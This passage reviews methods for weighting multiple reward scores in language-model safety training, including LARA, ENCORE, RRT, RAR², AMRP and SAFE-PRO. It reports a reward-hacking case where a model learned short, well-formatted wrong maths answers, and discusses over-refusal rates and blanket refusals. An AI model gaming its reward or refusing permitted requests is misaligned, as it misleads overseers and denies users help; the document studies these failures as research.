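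This makes replies with a high combined score more likely than in the original model. Raising $\lambda$ shifts probability from high-cost to low-cost replies, so the average cost cannot rise. A simple search can therefore find the smallest $\lambda$ that meets the limit, using a few sample replies to each of a small set of prompts.

Suppose there is one prompt with two equally likely replies, an answer and a refusal, and $\beta$ is 1. The answer has a reward of 2 and a cost of 3, and the refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −1. The limit is zero.

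| λ tried | Probability of the answer | Average cost | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | −0.52 | Lower |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.00 | Raise |
| 0.75 | 27% | 0.08 | Raise |
| 0.875 | 18% | −0.27 | Lower |

The search converges on a weight of about 0.77. At that weight, the model gives the unsafe answer a quarter of the time, because LARA, like Safe RLHF, limits only the average harm.

In use, the model writes several replies to each prompt and returns the one with the highest $R-\lambda C$. For Llama 3.2 3B, the search chose a weight of 0.6. Lower weights exceeded the harm limit, and higher ones met it but gave up more helpfulness than necessary. Chittepu and colleagues found that this method gave the best balance among those that leave the model unchanged, but Safe RLHF, which fine-tunes the model, did better.

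GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the selected replies hardly changed with $\lambda$, even when $\lambda$ was zero. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that the judge was mixing up helpfulness and harmlessness, since its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate scoring models. The weight may also have changed the scores more than it changed the replies' actual safety.

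To use LARA, the designer must supply a limit, a value of $\beta$ and a set of prompts that resembles what users will send. Its practical advantage is that a hospital and a chat service could use the same model with different limits. Each would need only a new search for $\lambda$, though both would have to generate several candidate replies for each user question.

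## Setting weights from the statistics of the scores

Setting a limit on harm requires a cost model trained on human labels. Methods that compute the weights from the scores' statistics need no new labels, but each assumes that some pattern in the scores indicates how much a score should count. Examples of such patterns are whether a grader's verdicts are consistent and whether a score is still rising during training. These assumptions conflict, since some methods lower the weight of a score that varies a lot and others raise it.

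### Less weight for scattered ratings

ENCORE, a method for combining safety rules, gives less weight to rules whose ratings are more scattered. In *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) took ten rules from the pool of 100 behind the Rule Adapter, such as respecting personal privacy and condemning violence. Llama 3 70B rated the replies in about 70,000 pairs from 0 to 1 on each rule. The pairs came from two public safety datasets in which people had marked the better reply, so the researchers could count how often that reply got the higher rating on each rule.

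They also calculated each rule's entropy, which measures how evenly its ratings spread over the values it uses:

$$H_k=-\sum_s p_s\ln p_s$$

Here $p_s$ is the share of rule $k$'s ratings that equal $s$. The entropy is 0 if a rule gives every reply the same rating, and $\ln 10$, or about 2.30, if it uses ten ratings equally often.

The higher a rule's entropy, the less often it agreed with people's choices. The correlation was −0.96 on one dataset and −0.93 on the two combined. In a further test with twenty rules and a smaller rater, it was −0.89. ENCORE therefore sets the weights as follows:

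$$w_k=\frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}$$

The designer chooses $\tau$, which is 2 by default. A much larger value makes the weights nearly equal, and a much smaller one gives almost all the weight to the rule with the lowest entropy. With $\tau=2$, a rule with $n$ equally common ratings gets a weight proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a rule with four equally common ratings gets half the weight of one that always gives the same rating.

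The formula doesn't use human choices, but Li and colleagues needed them to find the correlation. A developer who has only unlabelled replies in a new field can apply the formula but can't check whether the correlation holds there.

### What the theorem assumes

The paper supports the formula with a theorem that if weights are fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss and all start near zero, a rule with maximum entropy keeps a weight near zero. Each pair changes a rule's weight in proportion to the chosen reply's score on that rule minus the rejected reply's, multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 that is larger when the total reward ranks the pair wrongly. If it is random which reply scores higher on a rule, and by how much, the changes cancel out over many pairs and the weight hardly moves.

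That much is correct, but the proof's assumption that a rule with high entropy guesses at random is weak. Entropy depends only on how often each rating occurs, not on which replies receive it. Suppose rule A uses the ratings 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0 equally often, but always gives the chosen reply one of the five highest ratings and the rejected reply one of the five lowest. Suppose rule B rates every reply 1.

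| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 2.30 | 0 |
| Pairs in which the chosen reply gets the higher rating | 100% | 0% |
| Weight from ENCORE | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Weight in a Bradley-Terry fit that starts at zero | Keeps growing | Stays at zero |

ENCORE gives most of the weight to the useless rule, while the fit in the theorem would give it little. The total still ranks every pair correctly in this case, because rule B adds the same amount to both replies. But the differences between replies shrink to about a quarter, which weakens the reward relative to the KL penalty.

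ENCORE can rank two replies in the wrong order if rule B rates each reply 0.5 or 1 at random. The entropy of rule B's scores is then 0.69, and the weights are 0.31 for rule A and 0.69 for rule B. Suppose rule A gives the chosen reply 0.9 and the rejected one 0.3, while rule B happens to give them 0.5 and 1. The chosen reply leads by 0.05 with equal weights but trails by 0.16 with ENCORE's weights.

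Li and colleagues reply that a capable language model would rarely produce constant ratings. They add that such ratings, if they did occur, might reflect a confident judgment that every reply follows the rule. Even if so, a rule that every reply follows can't help to choose between replies. The conference version, *ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), adds that fitting the weights also gives less weight to rules that are only partly noisy, and calls entropy a "smooth proxy for informativeness". The argument works for noise, but ratings also spread out because some replies really are better than others.

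The case for ENCORE therefore rests on the measured correlation, which is strong and appears with two raters but comes from at most twenty rules, all written in the same style. The rules' wording may explain part of the correlation. The rule about condemning violence had notably high entropy, perhaps because many replies have no reason to condemn anything and the rater had to guess. A rule against insults is easier to apply because a reply on any subject can follow it.

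The result also depends on how one measures entropy. The formula ignores the distance between ratings, so a rule that alternates between 0.90 and 0.95 has the same entropy as one that alternates between 0 and 1. With a version for continuous ratings, which accounts for distance, the correlations ranged from −0.66 to −0.93. The researchers argue that this version suits the data less well because language models use only a few distinct ratings. ENCORE's weights did better than equal weights on RewardBench's safety section, so the formula can work even though the theorem doesn't justify it.

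### Criteria as exam questions

If every candidate answers an exam question correctly, the question doesn't help to tell strong candidates from weak ones. Item response theory, the statistical theory behind many exams, gives a measure of how well each question separates them. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria written for one prompt.

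The usual reward adds up the points that the rubric assigns to the criteria a reply meets. Rubric Response Theory (RRT), introduced in September 2026, instead estimates one hidden quality $z$ for each reply and uses it as the reward. The probability that a reply meets criterion $j$ is

$$P_j(z)=\Phi\big(a_j\,(z-b_j)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The difficulty $b_j$ is the quality at which a reply has an even chance of meeting the criterion. The discrimination $a_j$ sets how steeply the chance rises from there. If a reply's quality is 0.5 above the difficulty, it meets a criterion with a discrimination of 2 about 84 percent of the time, but one with a discrimination of 0.5 only about 60 percent of the time.

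A grader judges each criterion, and RRT finds the quality that best explains all the verdicts together, assuming that most replies are near average. Suppose a rubric has two criteria worth one point each, both with a difficulty of 0, and with discriminations of 2 and 0.5. One reply meets only the first, and another meets only the second. The usual reward gives both one point. If quality has a prior variance of 1, RRT gives them 0.36 and −0.36, because the first criterion is the better guide to quality.

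A small network predicts the difficulty and discrimination from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and training keeps updating it with the latest verdicts. Because RRT uses $\Phi$, both the difficulties and the discriminations affect how it ranks replies. With a logistic curve instead, it would rank them by a weighted sum, with the discriminations as weights.

RRT learns the discriminations without labels for which reply is better. A criterion gets a high discrimination if replies that meet it also tend to meet the others. This makes sense only if all the criteria reflect one underlying quality, as Yazdani and colleagues assume, but safety criteria often don't. A detailed answer to the request for bomb-making instructions might meet the criteria for accuracy, completeness and clarity and fail only the one on harm. If many replies followed this pattern, the harm criterion's discrimination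 would fall toward zero, so the most important verdict would hardly count. Yazdani and colleagues suggest that a model with several qualities could handle rubrics with such trade-offs.

The tests used mostly medical and scientific prompts, with GPT-5.5 as the grader. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, met 1.7 percentage points more criteria after training with RRT than after training with the rubrics' own points. For two other models, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 percentage points. Each result comes from a single training run, so it is uncertain whether RRT produces a better trained model.

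RRT is more reliable for reducing the grader's work. It can pick the criteria that are likely to be most informative about the current replies and skip the rest. When the grader judged only half of the criteria, Qwen3.5-4B came within 0.1 points of the score it reached with the usual reward and every criterion judged.

### More weight for criteria that vary

Yazdani and colleagues also tested two methods, POW3R and DIVA, that keep the weighted sum but raise a criterion's weight when replies to the same prompt differ on it. The model trained with RRT earned 75.5 percent of the rubric's points, compared with 74.7 percent with POW3R, 73.8 percent with the fixed points and 73.1 percent with DIVA.

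For yes-or-no criteria, DIVA's rule is nearly the reverse of ENCORE's. DIVA weights a criterion by the variance of its scores, and both variance and entropy are highest when half of the replies pass. But ENCORE measures variation across the whole dataset, where a rule's ratings may vary simply because the prompts do, while DIVA measures it among replies to the same prompt, which compete with each other in training.

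Weighting by variance has a drawback for safety, where serious violations should be rare. If one reply in 16 contains disallowed content, the variance of that criterion is about 0.06. If half of the replies contain an unnecessary apology, the variance of the apology criterion is 0.25. Weights proportional to variance would make the apology count more than four times as much as the disallowed content.

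### Separating differences from noise

Variation in scores between replies can also come from an inconsistent grader. Suppose a grader passes 8 of 16 replies on each of two criteria. If it graded the replies again, it would pass the same eight on the first criterion, but its verdicts on the second are effectively random. The two criteria look equally informative when each reply is graded only once on each.

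Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RAR²*, tell them apart by asking the grader for five verdicts on each reply. Their method, published in November 2026, estimates what share of the variation in the average verdicts comes from stable differences between replies:

$$\rho=\frac{\sigma_B^2}{\sigma_B^2+\sigma_W^2/K}$$

Here $\sigma_B^2$ is the variance between replies, $\sigma_W^2$ is the variance between verdicts on the same reply, and $K$ is the number of verdicts per reply. The coin-toss criterion has a $\rho$ of 0 and the consistent one has a $\rho$ of 1. If the grader passes good replies 70 percent of the time and poor ones 30 percent of the time, and half of the replies are good, $\rho$ is 0.16 with one verdict and 0.49 with five.

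RAR² drops a criterion for the current group of replies unless there is at least a 55 percent probability that $\rho$ is one half or more. The remaining criteria keep the weights designers gave them. RAR² also keeps a criterion when there is too little evidence to judge it, or when designers have protected it for normative reasons. In the experiments, this protection covered criteria whose weights were at least 8 in absolute value. The test doesn't depend on how often replies pass, so RAR² doesn't penalize a criterion for covering a rare violation if the grader catches it consistently.

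More than 40 percent of the criteria on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, had unstable verdicts. Qwen3-4B scored 49.7 percent on HealthBench when trained with RAR² and 46.2 percent when trained with every criterion. The average across all five test sets, which also covered finance, law and other professional work, was 33.7 with RAR², 32.1 with POW3R and 30.6 with every criterion. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs of HealthBench replies, experts preferred the RAR² model's reply in 72 cases and the other model's in nine.

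Removing the same share of criteria at random lowered every score, so the choice of criteria matters. The threshold also matters. With a threshold of 40 percent instead of 55, RAR² dropped few criteria and gained almost nothing. At 70 percent, it dropped about a quarter of the criteria on HealthBench and did worse than when it used them all.

A grader can be consistent and still be wrong. When Yin and colleagues removed the randomness from their grader's answers, the verdicts became more stable but agreed with experts much less often. Comparing repeated verdicts can therefore identify some bad criteria, but it can't replace a check against human labels like the one Mu and colleagues made for their propositions.

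### How equal weights can make a model worse

The methods so far fit the weights to verdicts and ratings. Others adjust the weights during training according to how each score changes, as a Lagrange multiplier does for harm. One reason to do this is that a model may learn the easy scores first and then stop improving on the hard one.

*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case of reward hacking in mathematics training. The reward was the plain sum of three scores between 0 and 1, for a correct answer, the required format and an acceptable length. Between steps 35 and 40, the average reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length scores together rose from 1.187 to 1.883 out of 2, because the model had learned to write short, neatly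 formatted answers that were mostly wrong.

In reward hacking, a model earns reward in ways its designers didn't intend, usually by exploiting a flawed score. Here all three scores measured something the designers wanted, but adding them up caused the problem. A wrong answer with the right format and length gets 2, while a correct answer with neither gets 1.

The training algorithm made recovery harder. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model write several replies to the same prompt, here eight, and turns each reward $R$ into an advantage relative to the group:

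$$A=\frac{R-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

If none of the eight answers is correct, they all get the same accuracy score, so that score can't be used to prefer one over another. Assuming for simplicity that every answer has the same chance of being correct, about 9 percent of groups contain no correct answer when accuracy is 0.258, and 47 percent contain none when it is 0.090. The model therefore has fewer chances to learn from a correct answer as it gets worse at mathematics.

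Something similar could happen in safety training. Blanket refusals are easy to learn and can get the highest scores for harmlessness and tone, so a model might settle on them before it learns to give useful, safe answers. Yuan and colleagues didn't test this.

### AMRP's three signals

To prevent this, Yuan and colleagues developed Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), which recalculates the weights during training from three signals. For each score $i$, it tracks a moving average $\mu_i$, a moving standard deviation $\sigma_i$ and the latest change in the average, $\Delta_i$. If $\bar\mu$ is the mean of all the averages, the signals are

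$$S_i=\text{softplus}\big(5(\bar\mu-\mu_i)\big),\qquad V_i=1+\frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i},\qquad P_i=\text{softplus}(-5\Delta_i)$$

where $\text{softplus}(u)=\ln(1+e^u)$, a function that is close to zero for very negative $u$ and close to $u$ for large positive $u$. $S_i$ is large if a score lags behind the others, $V_i$ if it varies a lot relative to its average, and $P_i$ if it is falling. The formulas use the default settings and leave out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. AMRP multiplies the three signals and rescales the products so that the weights average 1.

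The figures from step 40 illustrate the effect, assuming that format and length both average 0.94, each score for a reply is either 0 or 1, and none of the averages is changing.

| | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Shortfall, S | 2.89 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Volatility, V | 4.18 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Weight | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The correct but badly formatted answer now gets 2.87, and the neat wrong one gets about 0.13. In practice, AMRP would have started to raise the accuracy weight long before this point.

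The signals overlap. When replies rarely earn a yes-or-no score, its standard deviation is always large relative to its average, so a low average raises both $S_i$ and $V_i$. Still, when Yuan and colleagues removed any one signal, average accuracy on the test sets fell from 60.7 percent to about 56 or 57 percent.

AMRP assumes that the scores are sound. A score that a grader assigns at random averages about 0.5, varies widely and never improves. Once the other scores approach 1, AMRP will shift weight to the random one, which is the kind of score RAR² is designed to remove. A score that the model cannot improve can gain weight in the same way.

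### Accuracy against the average

Yuan and colleagues compared AMRP with equal weights and with DRBO, an earlier method that moves the weights using one statistic at a time. One version of DRBO favors scores that have recently improved, and the other favors low scores. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over three sets of mathematics problems:

| Weights | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
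|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 | 45.97 |
| Equal | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 | 75.35 |
| DRBO, favors improving scores | 51.15 | 95.59 | 95.48 | 80.74 |
| DRBO, favors low scores | 43.52 | 97.03 | 96.91 | 79.15 |
| AMRP | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 | 66.75 |

AMRP was the only one of the four methods that made the model better at mathematics than it was before training, but it scored lowest on the average that equal weights are meant to maximise. The paper's explanation is that hard problems need long reasoning, so the model can reach the length limit before it completes the required format.

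Whether AMRP's result is better depends on what the designer values. If format and length count equally, AMRP beats equal weights only when accuracy makes up more than about 51 percent of the total, and it beats the better version of DRBO only when accuracy makes up more than about 73 percent. Most people who want a mathematics model would probably give accuracy that much weight, but that is a judgment about the model's purpose and can't be derived from the statistics.

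AMRP gave accuracy more weight because it was the hardest score to earn. In mathematics, accuracy is also the most important score, but the same formula would have given most of the weight to format if the format had been hard to get right and the problems easy to answer.

Yuan and colleagues also tried favoring accuracy by hand, with fixed weights of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 each for format and length, which raised accuracy to 45.9 percent. But these weights give the same reward, 1.5, to a correct answer that fails on format and length and to a wrong answer that passes on both. Weights of 2, 0.5 and 0.5 would have given the correct answer 2 and the wrong one 1, but the comparison does not include them.

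Accuracy also depended heavily on the algorithm. With equal weights, it was 37.5 percent under GRPO and 54.3 percent under PPO. AMRP raised the PPO figure to 57.8 percent, a much smaller gain than under GRPO. Much of the loss in accuracy from equal weights therefore seems to come from combining them with GRPO.

AMRP's results were clearer on other tasks and models. On DeepSeek-Math-7B, it slightly raised both accuracy and the average of the three scores. On questions that required cited answers, the average of correctness and citation quality rose from 51.0 to 59.1 on Qwen3-4B and from 59.2 to 75.6 on Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers trained on ArmoRM's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, AMRP gained only about half a point over equal weights. Those scores mostly rose together, so there was little imbalance to correct.

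### Rescaling and preset targets

GDPO, a variant of GRPO, deals with imbalance by computing a separate advantage for each score, dividing by that score's standard deviation within the group, and then adding the advantages. If one reply in eight is correct, its accuracy advantage is about 2.6, whereas if half of the replies have the right format, their format advantage is 1. Rare successes therefore count for more even when the nominal weights are equal. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, GDPO with equal weights reached an accuracy of 52.5 percent, and adding AMRP raised it to 57.2 percent.

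In AdaReward, the method from *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), designers set a target for each score's average. The method raises a score's weight while the average is below the target and lowers the weight more slowly once the average is above it. Designers also set a minimum and a maximum for each weight. AdaReward resembles enforcing a constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, except that the maximum can stop a weight from growing as far as the target requires.

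Qian and colleagues used AdaReward to train a language model that judges other models' replies. Four scores covered the model's verdicts, the quality of its deliberation, its efficiency and its format. The model scored 91.3 percent on RewardBench with adaptive weights and GDPO, compared with 89.7 percent with fixed weights. On RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to subtle differences between replies, it scored 87.5 percent with adaptive weights and 85.0 percent with fixed weights.

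### Weights from gradients

A fixed weighted sum can also miss good compromises, and rescaling the scores doesn't fix this. Suppose training could produce three models, with helpfulness and safety scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45). No fixed weights would make the balanced model the best, because it always scores 0.45 of the total weight, while one of the two extremes scores at least half. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, argue that changing the weights during training can help find such compromises.

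They offer two methods. The simpler one keeps the designer's weights and multiplies the whole reward by a number between 0.5 and 2. The number is larger when the latest version of the model achieves a combination of scores that earlier versions did not. They measure this by hypervolume, which for two scores is the total area covered by the rectangles that stretch from the origin to each point reached so far. Suppose earlier versions scored (0.8, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.7), which cover an area of 0.47. A new version at (0.7, 0.6) increases the area to 0.51, which makes the multiplier about 0.56, compared with 0.5 if the area had not increased.

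This multiplier changes how strongly the model learns from a step but not the balance between the scores. It should have no effect in the usual form of GRPO, where dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels any multiplier that all the replies share. Lu and colleagues nevertheless report 85.0 percent accuracy with the multiplier and 83.2 percent without it in one of their GRPO comparisons. Unless their version of GRPO leaves out the division, the gap roughly indicates how much the results vary by chance.

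The other method changes the weights themselves. At each step, it computes the gradient $g_i$ for every score, which is the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to raise that score fastest. It then updates the weights:

$$w_i\;\leftarrow\;w_i\,\exp\big(c\;g_i\cdot\textstyle\sum_k g_k\big)$$

The constant $c$ sets how fast the weights change, and the method rescales them to add up to 1. A score gains weight if its gradient is large or if improving it also improves the others. With Qwen3-8B and GRPO, this method matched the 83.6 percent accuracy of the best fixed weights, with replies of 650 tokens instead of 831. The weight on short replies quickly fell to about 0.2, and most of that weight shifted to accuracy.

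If two scores conflict, the update can shift weight toward the one with the larger gradient. Suppose the gradients for helpfulness and harmlessness point in opposite directions, with lengths of 3 and 1. Their sum points toward helpfulness with a length of 2. With $c=0.1$ and equal starting weights, one update raises the weight on helpfulness to 0.69 and lowers the weight on harmlessness to 0.31. Lu and colleagues prove that the ratio between two weights stays bounded if the step sizes shrink fast enough, but this doesn't guarantee a good balance.

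They also found that both methods helped little when the goals truly conflicted. On two other models, shorter replies were always less accurate, and adjusting the weights brought only limited gains.

### Tests on safety scores

ENCORE is the only method described here that its developers tested on a set of safety rules. They measured how well a reward model ranks pairs of replies, but didn't train a language model against the reward. RRT and RAR² used rubrics from medicine and other professions, where a bad answer can do harm, but their tests didn't cover when a model should refuse.

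The closest test of moving weights is Lu and colleagues' experiment with SafeSQL, a set of programming tasks. The model had to write code that retrieves the right data from a database and resists SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into a query. Both of their methods achieved better combinations of accuracy and security than fixed weights. But code can be both correct and secure, so these goals conflict less than helping with a dangerous request and refusing it. Yuan and colleagues leave safety training to future work.

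AMRP would need changes before anyone used it for that purpose, because it compares each score only with the other scores. Suppose harmlessness averages 0.95 and helpfulness 0.60, and the two are equally volatile and steady. AMRP then gives harmlessness a weight of 0.44 and helpfulness 1.56, a ratio of about 0.28. In the earlier bomb-making example, harmlessness had to count at least 0.8 times as much as helpfulness for the refusal to earn the higher reward, so with these weights the model would be rewarded more for giving the instructions. The weight on harmlessness would rise again only after the model had become more harmful. AMRP lets designers multiply a score's weight by a constant, but they would have to set that constant by hand.

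## The case for setting the composition by hand or using one judge

If designers have to set one constant by hand to make AMRP put safety first, opponents of fitting can ask why designers shouldn't set all the weights by hand. Some developers do. Others multiply the scores instead of adding them, or have a single judge read the written policy and score each reply.

### Priorities written as numbers

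Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Is Not Enough*, train models that take both images and text. A user might send a photo of bleach and an acidic toilet cleaner and write "follow the instructions on the labels". Using one product is fine, but mixing them releases chlorine gas, so the model should ask what the user intends. The method, SAFE-PRO, uses this reward:

$$R=1.0\,R_{\text{safe}}-0.3\,R_{\text{over}}+0.2\,R_{\text{help}}+0.05\,R_{\text{eff}}$$

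$R_{\text{safe}}$ is 1 if a judge model rates the final answer safe and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{over}}$ is 1 if the model refuses a harmless request, and $R_{\text{help}}$ runs from 0 to 1. The efficiency score $R_{\text{eff}}$ is 1.5 if the model asks no questions and falls to 0 if it asks three, the maximum.

| Reply | Reward |
|---|---|
| Safe and fully helpful, no questions | 1.275 |
| Safe and fully helpful, three questions | 1.200 |
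| Worst safe reply: a needless, useless refusal after three questions | 0.700 |
| Best unsafe reply: fully helpful, no questions | 0.275 |

Every safe reply outranks every unsafe one, and would do so with any safety weight above 0.575, the most that the other three terms can change the reward. Anyone can check this by adding up the weights, which isn't possible with ArmoRM's gate because its weights change with every prompt.

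Cai and colleagues chose this order because of failures they had seen. Rewards borrowed from earlier question-asking systems penalized extra turns, which discouraged the model from asking questions when they mattered most. When safety and over-refusal had about equal weights, the model swung between refusing harmless requests and complying with unsafe ones.

A score with a low weight can still matter in SAFE-PRO, which trains with GRPO on groups of eight replies. If all eight are safe, the safety term cancels out, and dividing by the standard deviation scales up the remaining differences. Those differences come only from the low-weight scores, so the model can still learn to be helpful once it is reliably safe.

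After training with SAFE-PRO, a 7B model refused 19.7 percent of the prompts in MOSSBench, a set of harmless requests that look dangerous, compared with 24.6 percent before. Trained without the over-refusal penalty, it refused 33.5 percent. The penalty is therefore useful, but apart from the early runs with about equal weights, Cai and colleagues report only the effect of removing whole terms, so there is no evidence that a weight of 0.3 works better than 0.2 or 0.5.

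*Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a reward with fixed point values. Its method, ASCL, trains a model to decide when to use a tool for looking up 107 safety rules. Wang, Wang and colleagues describe the reward as being in the style of rule-based rewards, but they set the points themselves. They use "sensitive" for prompts that sound dangerous but deserve an answer.

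| Reply | Harmful prompt | Sensitive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answer | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Refusal | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Unsafe answer | 0 | 1.0 |

A reply loses 0.4 points for each faulty lookup and gets zero overall if it cites an invented rule. The table also gives an unsafe answer to a sensitive prompt more points than a needless refusal, which is debatable, and SAFE-PRO would rank them the other way round. This may rarely matter, since the prompts are harmless, but the points make the choice easy to notice and correct.

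After reinforcement learning, an 8B model trained with ASCL wrongly refused an average of 4.3 percent of the prompts on five over-refusal tests, down from 15.0 percent, and its average safety score rose from 97.2 to 99.0 percent. The true improvement may be smaller, because the same safety classifier, Qwen3Guard, judged the replies in both training and testing. Nearly three quarters of the drop in over-refusal also came from OR-Bench-Hard, and the sensitive training prompts were taken from OR-Bench too. The points don't account for all of the improvement, since the training algorithm also gave more influence to whichever kind of reply, with or without a lookup, was rarer in a group.

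Hand-set points work better in SAFE-PRO and ASCL than they would have in OpenAI's rule-based rewards, because SAFE-PRO and ASCL use only bounded scores from judge models, so a weight of 1.0 keeps its meaning. OpenAI added its rules to a reward model with an arbitrary scale, and in the earlier malware example a new reward model was enough to reverse the ranking. Bounded scores don't remove the problem completely, since a judge that rates every reply between 0.4 and 0.6 for helpfulness gives that score little influence. Still, one of the main reasons for fitting weights becomes weaker as developers replace reward models with judges.

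Supporters of fitted weights can reply that ASCL has adopted part of their method. It uses different points for harmful and sensitive prompts, just as rule-based rewards use separate weights for each response type.

A designer can also express a priority as a rule about training updates. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds up four safety scores with hand-set weights and trains on safety and reasoning tasks together. If the safety update would make reasoning worse, the method removes the conflicting part. Suppose the model has two parameters, the best direction for reasoning is (0, 1), and the best direction for safety is (2, −1). The method changes the safety update to (2, 0), which no longer works against reasoning. For small steps, this protects reasoning without a weight for trading safety against reasoning. It also puts reasoning first whenever the two conflict, which many designers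 of safety training might not want.

### Replies that no weighted sum can choose

Opponents of fitting have a stronger argument against weighted sums in general. As in the earlier example of three models, suppose a model can give three replies to the same prompt:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Sum, weights 0.3 and 0.7 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |
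| Empty refusal | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Partial answer | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

No weights put the balanced option, the partial answer, first, so fitting the weights to more data won't help a designer who wants it to win. Multiplying the scores ranks it first without any weights.

Multiplying two scores works like adding them with weights that depend on the reply. If helpfulness is $h$ and safety is $s$, raising safety by 0.1 raises $h\cdot s$ by $0.1h$. Safety therefore matters a lot in a helpful reply and very little in a useless one, and helpfulness matters most when the reply is safe.

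It is less obvious that the partial answer should win. For two ordinary qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, a balanced reply is usually better than one that fails completely on either. But if a safety score of 0.45 means that the reply contains some dangerous instructions, many written policies would require the empty refusal. So although the example proves that a weighted sum can't express every preference, designers of safety rewards may not need the preferences it can't express.

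Fitted methods can also rank the partial answer first. Rule-based rewards already multiply several propositions to form the class features before summing. A harm limit can work too if it applies to each reply. If every reply needs a safety score of at least 0.4, the full answer is excluded and the partial answer is the most helpful one left. A limit on average safety is not enough, because a model could also meet it, and be more helpful, by giving the full answer 60 percent of the time and refusing otherwise.

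A product can't make up for a bad score either. These are the three requests from the first example:

| Request | Product for the full answer | Product for the refusal | Correct choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning products | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.10 | Answer |
| Bomb-making | 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.10 | Refuse |
| Third, forbidden request | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.10 | Refuse |

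The product gets the third request wrong, and so would any other fixed formula that gives safer replies a higher reward. The forbidden answer is as helpful as the answer about cleaning products and has a higher safety score, while the two refusals have identical scores. A formula that rewards the cleaning answer more than its refusal must therefore also reward the forbidden answer more than its refusal. A gate can rank both pairs correctly because it fits the weights to each prompt.

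### The product behind GPT-5

OpenAI avoided this problem by changing what the helpfulness score measures. In the safe-completions reward for GPT-5, which multiplies helpfulness by safety, Yuan and colleagues count indirect help as well as direct help. A refusal can score well if it explains the reason and offers useful alternatives. If such a refusal of the third request scores 0.7 for helpfulness instead of 0.1, its reward is 0.70, higher than the 0.63 for the forbidden answer. A needless refusal of the cleaning question must still score below 0.54, so the helpfulness model has to give low scores to alternatives that are a poor substitute for an answer.

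The safety score is 1 for a reply that fully complies with the policy, 0 for a severe violation, and in between for a borderline or minor one. The reward is this score multiplied by helpfulness, so a severe violation gets nothing, however helpful it is. But a bare refusal also gets a low reward. A refusal with a helpfulness of 0.05 and perfect safety gets 0.05, while a reply with a helpfulness of 0.9 and a safety score of 0.1 gets 0.09. The reply that is nearly a severe violation gets the higher reward, which SAFE-PRO's weights prevent for any reply its judge considers unsafe. Training the model to write better refusals makes this less likely, but the formula still allows it.

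Yuan and colleagues wanted to improve replies to dual-use requests, where the same information could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave detailed calculations for igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance when the question sounded like an engineering problem, but refused when the user asked for the same information in more suspicious words. GPT-5 did not give the figures even when the wording was neutral, but it pointed to safety standards and offered to draft a checklist for a supplier.

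OpenAI also trained two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated 90 percent of the safe-completion model's replies safe, and 87 percent of the refusal-trained model's. In direct comparisons, they found the safe-completion model more helpful 53 percent of the time and the refusal-trained model 30 percent. The reviewers never saw OpenAI's policy, so the result doesn't depend on the judge used in training. However, the automatic grader rated the safe-completion model slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit behavior.

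This is good evidence for safe-completions as a whole, but weak evidence for multiplying the scores. The two models learned from different example replies as well as different rewards, and neither trained on a weighted sum of the same two scores. Much of the benefit may come from rewarding helpful refusals, which a weighted sum could also do. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that uses other methods to similarly train models to explain themselves and suggest safer alternatives instead of only refusing.

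### Exponents are weights too

A plain product seems to have no weights, but it treats a 10 percent loss of helpfulness as exactly as bad as a 10 percent loss of safety. A designer who disagrees can raise the scores to different powers. Orme, Yu and Tan (2026), in *SafeCtrl-RL*, use

$$R=q^{\alpha\beta}\,s^{(1-\alpha)\beta}$$

where $q$ is the quality of a reply and $s$ its safety. They set $\alpha$ to 0.6 and $\beta$ to 10, which gives $q^6s^4$. For a reply with a quality of 0.9 and a safety score of 0.6, the reward is about 0.07. With $\beta=1$, it would be about 0.76. Changing $\beta$ never changes which of two replies ranks higher, but a large value leaves little reward for anything short of near-perfect scores.

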